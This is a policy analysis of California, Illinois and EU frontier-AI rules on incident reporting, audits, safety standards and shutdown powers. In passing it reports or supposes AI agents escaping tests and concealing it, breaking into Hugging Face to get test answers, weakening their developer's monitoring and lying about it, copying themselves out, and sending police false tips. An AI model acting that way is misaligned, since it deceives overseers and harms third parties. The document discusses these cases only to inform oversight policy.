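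The equivalent for AI is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If five developers each had 19 near misses a year, the same number as the cases of misbehaviour OpenAI has published, researchers would have 350 near misses in less than four years. They would need more if the cases came in clusters, as happened when a single configuration error connected Anthropic's models to the internet in several tests.

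The state laws exclude most near misses, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. To avoid a flood of trivial reports, Gailmard and colleagues propose mandatory reporting of severe events and voluntary reporting of lesser ones, with regular reviews to make more reports mandatory if necessary. The data-breach laws partly support their caution, because forcing organisations to announce low-risk breaches appears to have backfired. But those laws mostly concern public notices, which people may start to ignore, whereas an agency can hire staff to sort reports by importance.

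Near misses are informative only about the dangers they resemble. An agent that escapes from a test and conceals what it did has already done part of what a catastrophic loss of control would involve. But even many such escapes would reveal almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The closest thing to a near miss for that hazard might be a user who obtained dangerous instructions from a model despite its safeguards but never acted on them. A developer would find such a case only if it searched its records.

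### Protection for those who report

People report their own mistakes more readily when they won't lose their job or licence for doing so. The aviation system offers the strongest protection of the three in the table.

| System | Who reports | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Pilots and others, voluntarily | Immunity from civil liability and from FAA penalties such as suspension of a flying certificate |
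| The FDA's MedWatch, for drugs and devices | Manufacturers must; health workers and patients may | A shield from civil liability for health workers who report voluntarily |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | Protection from retaliation for certain employees, but no immunity for the company |

California's system is a little like aviation's. Cal OES receives the reports but can't issue fines, much as NASA receives aviation reports but only the FAA can punish pilots. Unlike NASA's system, which keeps reporters anonymous, Cal OES may pass a developer's report to other parts of government. Illinois is further from the aviation model because its developers must report directly to the attorney general, who can seek penalties against them.

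Copying aviation exactly would be a mistake, because a pilot who reports an error usually gained little by making it, whereas a company may have saved millions by cutting a test short. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a developer that reports promptly and openly avoids punishment unless it was wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. That would reduce the advantage of staying silent, but it could also let a company escape punishment for ordinary carelessness by reporting quickly. It therefore makes more sense for near misses than for incidents that hurt someone.

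### A regulator that investigates

Kesari estimates that requiring notice of a data breach to a state regulator did more good than the basic requirement to notify the people affected. One plausible reason is that regulators can investigate and recover money for victims, while most people who receive a notice can do little more than change a password. Drug safety provides a more direct example. Gailmard and colleagues describe a project that academic researchers began in 1998 to investigate individual suspected drug reactions. The project found serious reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and found them faster than the FDA did working alone. Some of these findings led to new warnings on drug labels.

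Federal cybersecurity officials have had success with a simpler follow-up. Under a pilot that began in 2022, they warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, and the organisations dealt with over 3 million of those weaknesses. These are the agency's own figures, and they don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented.

Investigation is not enough without the will to act on its findings. Inspectors had been issuing more than one citation a day at the Upper Big Branch mine, and it was still operating when it exploded.

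The California attorney general investigated OpenAI after a break-in that the victim had already made public, so the investigation doesn't show that the reporting system can uncover undisclosed break-ins. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to determine the cause of an incident or the developer to explain it, so two companies could have the same failure a month apart without anyone outside them realizing it.

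## Audits, state standards and shutdown powers

An auditor who can read a company's records might find failures that were never reported to a state agency. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and California has passed rules for the auditors. Europe already makes developers justify the risks they take. California's governor has gone further, proposing that the state set safety standards and have the power to shut down dangerous models.

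### The Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor once a year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

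The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read this material on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess internal controls, such as whether safety staff have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

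METR classes this as a procedural audit because the act does not direct the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test each new model for help with pathogens, and a test shows that one model gives usable instructions. The auditor would check that the company ran the test, published a summary of the result and took any further steps its framework requires. If the framework requires no further steps, the company would pass by running the test and publishing the summary.

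The audit may also cover only part of the act. Latham & Watkins describe a check on compliance with the whole act, but METR quotes the narrower wording "the requirements of this Section", which refers to the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so on METR's reading, which follows the text more closely, the auditor would not directly check whether the company had reported every critical safety incident. The audit would still partly cover incidents, because the auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, and the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

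Even a procedural audit would settle some disputes that outsiders can't. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the public had only OpenAI's account of its reasons, but an auditor could have read the internal records.

The main practical objection is that few people can do the audits. Latham & Watkins expect the requirements to shrink the pool of candidates considerably at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. They suggest that firms in related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, could learn the work by 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers hold a trial audit first. The shortage is less serious than it sounds, because only a handful of companies are large frontier developers and Illinois therefore needs only a few good audit teams.

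But such a small market makes it harder for auditors to be independent of the companies that pay them. If only five companies buy audits, an auditor that offends one of them could lose a fifth of its possible business. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't address this problem. Publishing a signed report helps a little, because a disaster would damage a lenient auditor's reputation. A better remedy is government or pooled funding for evaluators, which Anthropic has suggested in a policy framework quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

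### California's rules for auditors

California still doesn't require any AI developer to undergo an audit, but on September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits.

SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. An IVO would therefore examine the risks themselves, which the Illinois auditor need not do. However, nobody has to hire one, and the state sets no maximum level of risk for a model. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An IVO must report to the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not on its findings about individual models.

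A developer might hire an IVO anyway to prepare for lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A 2025 version of the bill offered developers much stronger protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators were probably right to drop the presumption, because it would have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient certifier.

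SB 813 also lost the provision closest to a safety standard. Until August 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. TechNet, a trade association, warned of a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar schemes. Committee staff suggested that specialist working groups could draft the standards. The final act keeps the working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but has no commission or tiers.

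The Senate passed an earlier version 31–7 in January and the final one 39–0 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The last opponents may have changed their votes because the bill had been weakened or because of the break-ins disclosed that summer.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates who may audit. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to join the company can apply once the audit ends.

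One useful provision requires auditors to describe what they could not examine, including material gaps in their access. If a company withheld its test records, the auditor would have to note that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Trade associations have opposed audit requirements, arguing that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" and lacks agreed standards. The committee's staff took this as a reason to build the profession first, which SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to do. That is reasonable if a requirement eventually follows. Without one, few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy, and the shortage of auditors will remain an argument against requiring audits. Illinois may solve this problem by creating paying customers a year before California opens its register.

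### Europe's duty to justify and reduce risk

The European code of practice comes closer to a substantive duty. According to METR's summary, a developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a report before putting a high-risk model on the European market. The report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and document how the company has reduced them. In the pathogen example, the developer would have to convince a regulator that releasing the model was still acceptable, and publishing the bad test result would not be enough.

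The code lets each company choose its own test of what is acceptable, but it sets minimum requirements on some subjects. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects its model weights, whereas the code requires that protection to keep out at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The code also calls for independent evaluators to examine each new frontier model, and the most capable ones at least every six months. There is an exception for a new model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer.

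A company that has not signed the voluntary code, such as Meta, must still show in some other way that it meets the AI Act duties the code covers. On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. Four months is too short to judge how firmly it will do so.

A regulator doesn't have to measure a risk to see that a company's argument for accepting it is bad. It can notice that the company has ignored a hazard or relied on a test that the model could have recognised as a test, and it can compare the arguments of several developers. This partly answers critics who might object that, without an agreed standard, "acceptable" will mean whatever a company's lawyers can defend. These checks work less well against a careful argument built on a wrong test result.

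### California's November recommendations

Newsom ordered new AI safety proposals in September 2026, amid alarm over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting report came out on November 18. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

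- the state, and not the companies, set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow
- independent testers examine models throughout training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of safety incident
- companies have verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

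None of this is law, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That article draws on the governor's press releases and quotes only supporters, so it doesn't show how strongly companies will resist.

Under SB 53, each company writes the rules it must follow, and it can raise a threshold it finds inconvenient if it publishes a justification. A baseline standard would end this by having the state set thresholds that companies could not raise.

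It is hard to decide what a testing standard should require. In March 2024 Anthropic argued that outside testing should probably become a legal requirement, but that it wasn't yet clear which standards would be appropriate. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go "beyond transparency" to binding rules like those for aircraft. In an essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he called for qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Such tests would need an agreed pass mark. Aviation regulators can specify the load a wing must bear, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how much help a model may give with a pathogen.

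California could start with a standard for containing models during tests, even if one for biological risk has to wait. Testers can already determine whether a supposedly isolated test environment is connected to the internet, and a configuration error of this kind preceded several of Anthropic's break-ins. The standard would need regular updating, which is the best argument for the standing body that legislators removed from SB 813.

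Extending the standards to "all AI companies" would be a large change from SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on a few rich developers. A small company that makes a scheduling assistant does not need a containment protocol, so the standards would need to vary with the danger each company's systems pose.

### Wider incident reporting and OpenAI's proposal

Two detailed proposals would widen incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The state could adjust the list by regulation as it learned which events matter.

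On August 21, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal defines these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

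The table applies each approach to four events. The last two columns are interpretations of proposals that nobody has yet written into law.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face for test answers | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |
| An agent weakens its developer's monitoring and lies about it | Arguable | No | Yes |
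| A model sends police a false tip through a public form | No | No | Probably |

OpenAI's definition is narrow, but the monitoring duty it proposes would fix a weakness in SB 53, under which a company that doesn't monitor its models has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena want each report to include more information, such as how the company detected the event, how long that took and whether it had seen earlier signs. To limit the burden, they suggest that a company first send a short notice and then give the details once it has dealt with the problem. They would also give officials power to investigate and have agencies share what they learn with governors and legislatures.

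Some observers doubt OpenAI's motives. The company opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave the cynical reading that OpenAI can advertise its unreleased models' hacking ability and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode found the company's account of its past support "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because policymakers are not used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release.

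The proposal gives little support to the more serious suspicion that OpenAI wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Monitoring a model should cost far less than training one at the frontier, and OpenAI would have to do it too. The narrow definition is a better reason for distrust, since it covers the kind of incident OpenAI had already had to admit and leaves out deception inside the company. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has also called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. That goes well beyond what narrow self-interest would suggest, although OpenAI risks little by asking for it while Congress is deadlocked.

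### Shutdown orders and a cap on self-improvement

The November recommendations go beyond SB 1047's shutdown duty by letting a state official order a shutdown. Such an order would work on a model that runs only on the company's own computers, but not on copies of the weights that the public has downloaded or thieves have stolen. Protecting the weights is therefore as important as the power to order a shutdown.

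Shutdown powers also depend on officials learning of emergencies quickly, but California normally allows developers 15 days to report an incident. An official who learns of an emergency two weeks late can prevent little of the harm. Wider and faster reporting is therefore the recommendation that would do the most to make shutdown powers effective.

Officials could also shut down a model that was harmless. Suppose its developer earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, and a one-day shutdown would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. The shutdown makes sense if the chance of disaster that day is above 2.7%, counting only the developer's lost revenue. If customers who rely on the model lose nine times as much as the developer, the chance has to be above 27%. Few people could estimate that chance in an afternoon, and California would need to employ some of them. Short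 shutdown orders and quick court review would limit the losses from a mistaken order.

The cap on recursive self-improvement is the least developed idea in practice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who praised the report, called this part a ban, whereas the governor's office calls it a power to impose a cap. Either version would need a definition of "without human input". For example, AI agents might design a new model, write the code and run the experiments, and a manager might then approve the result with one click. If the click counts as human input, any company can avoid the cap, but if it doesn't, the state has to decide how much human involvement is enough. A workable cap would probably limit something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power a company gives to experiments that AI agents run by themselves.

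Only the companies hold the evidence needed to enforce such a cap. Developers could also move the research out of California. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum. Either would address moves to other states, but not to other countries.

### Whether disclosure or the break-ins led to these steps

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, 2026. If the incidents of that summer produced the stricter proposals, those proposals should come after that date.

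| Step | Date | Before or after |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Jerry McNerney introduces SB 813 | February 2025 | Before |
| California's working group proposes outside evaluation together with disclosure | March 2025 | Before |
| Illinois legislature passes the audit requirement | May 2026 | Before |
| Anthropic's chief executive calls for binding tests | June 2026 | Before |
| OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | August 2026 | After |
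| Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | After |
| Newsom orders work on shutdown powers | September 2026 | After |
| California recommends standards, shutdown orders and a cap | November 2026 | After |

Policymakers were clearly moving toward audits before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists outside evaluation alongside disclosure in the working group's draft advice, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as carrying out that advice. Later events may still have helped bring audits about. Illinois legislators and Amodei both acted soon after the Mythos announcement, and McNerney mentioned the threat from AI agents on the day Newsom signed the bill.

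In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that included one version of the shutdown power, but in 2026 he asked for another. His office cites dozens of recent incidents as the reason for the November report. The incidents are the most likely cause of his change in position, though more capable models and a shift in public opinion could explain some of it.

Those incidents did not come to light through SB 53, but the disclosure laws provided something more basic, a document to audit. An Illinois auditor can check whether a company followed its framework only because the company must publish one and follow it.

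California will soon have a better test of whether official disclosures lead to stricter law. Cal OES's first yearly report on incidents is due from January 1, 2027, just as Becerra takes office and legislators start work on the November recommendations. If they rely on that report, rather than only on newspapers and company blog posts, the law will have begun to supply evidence as its supporters intended.
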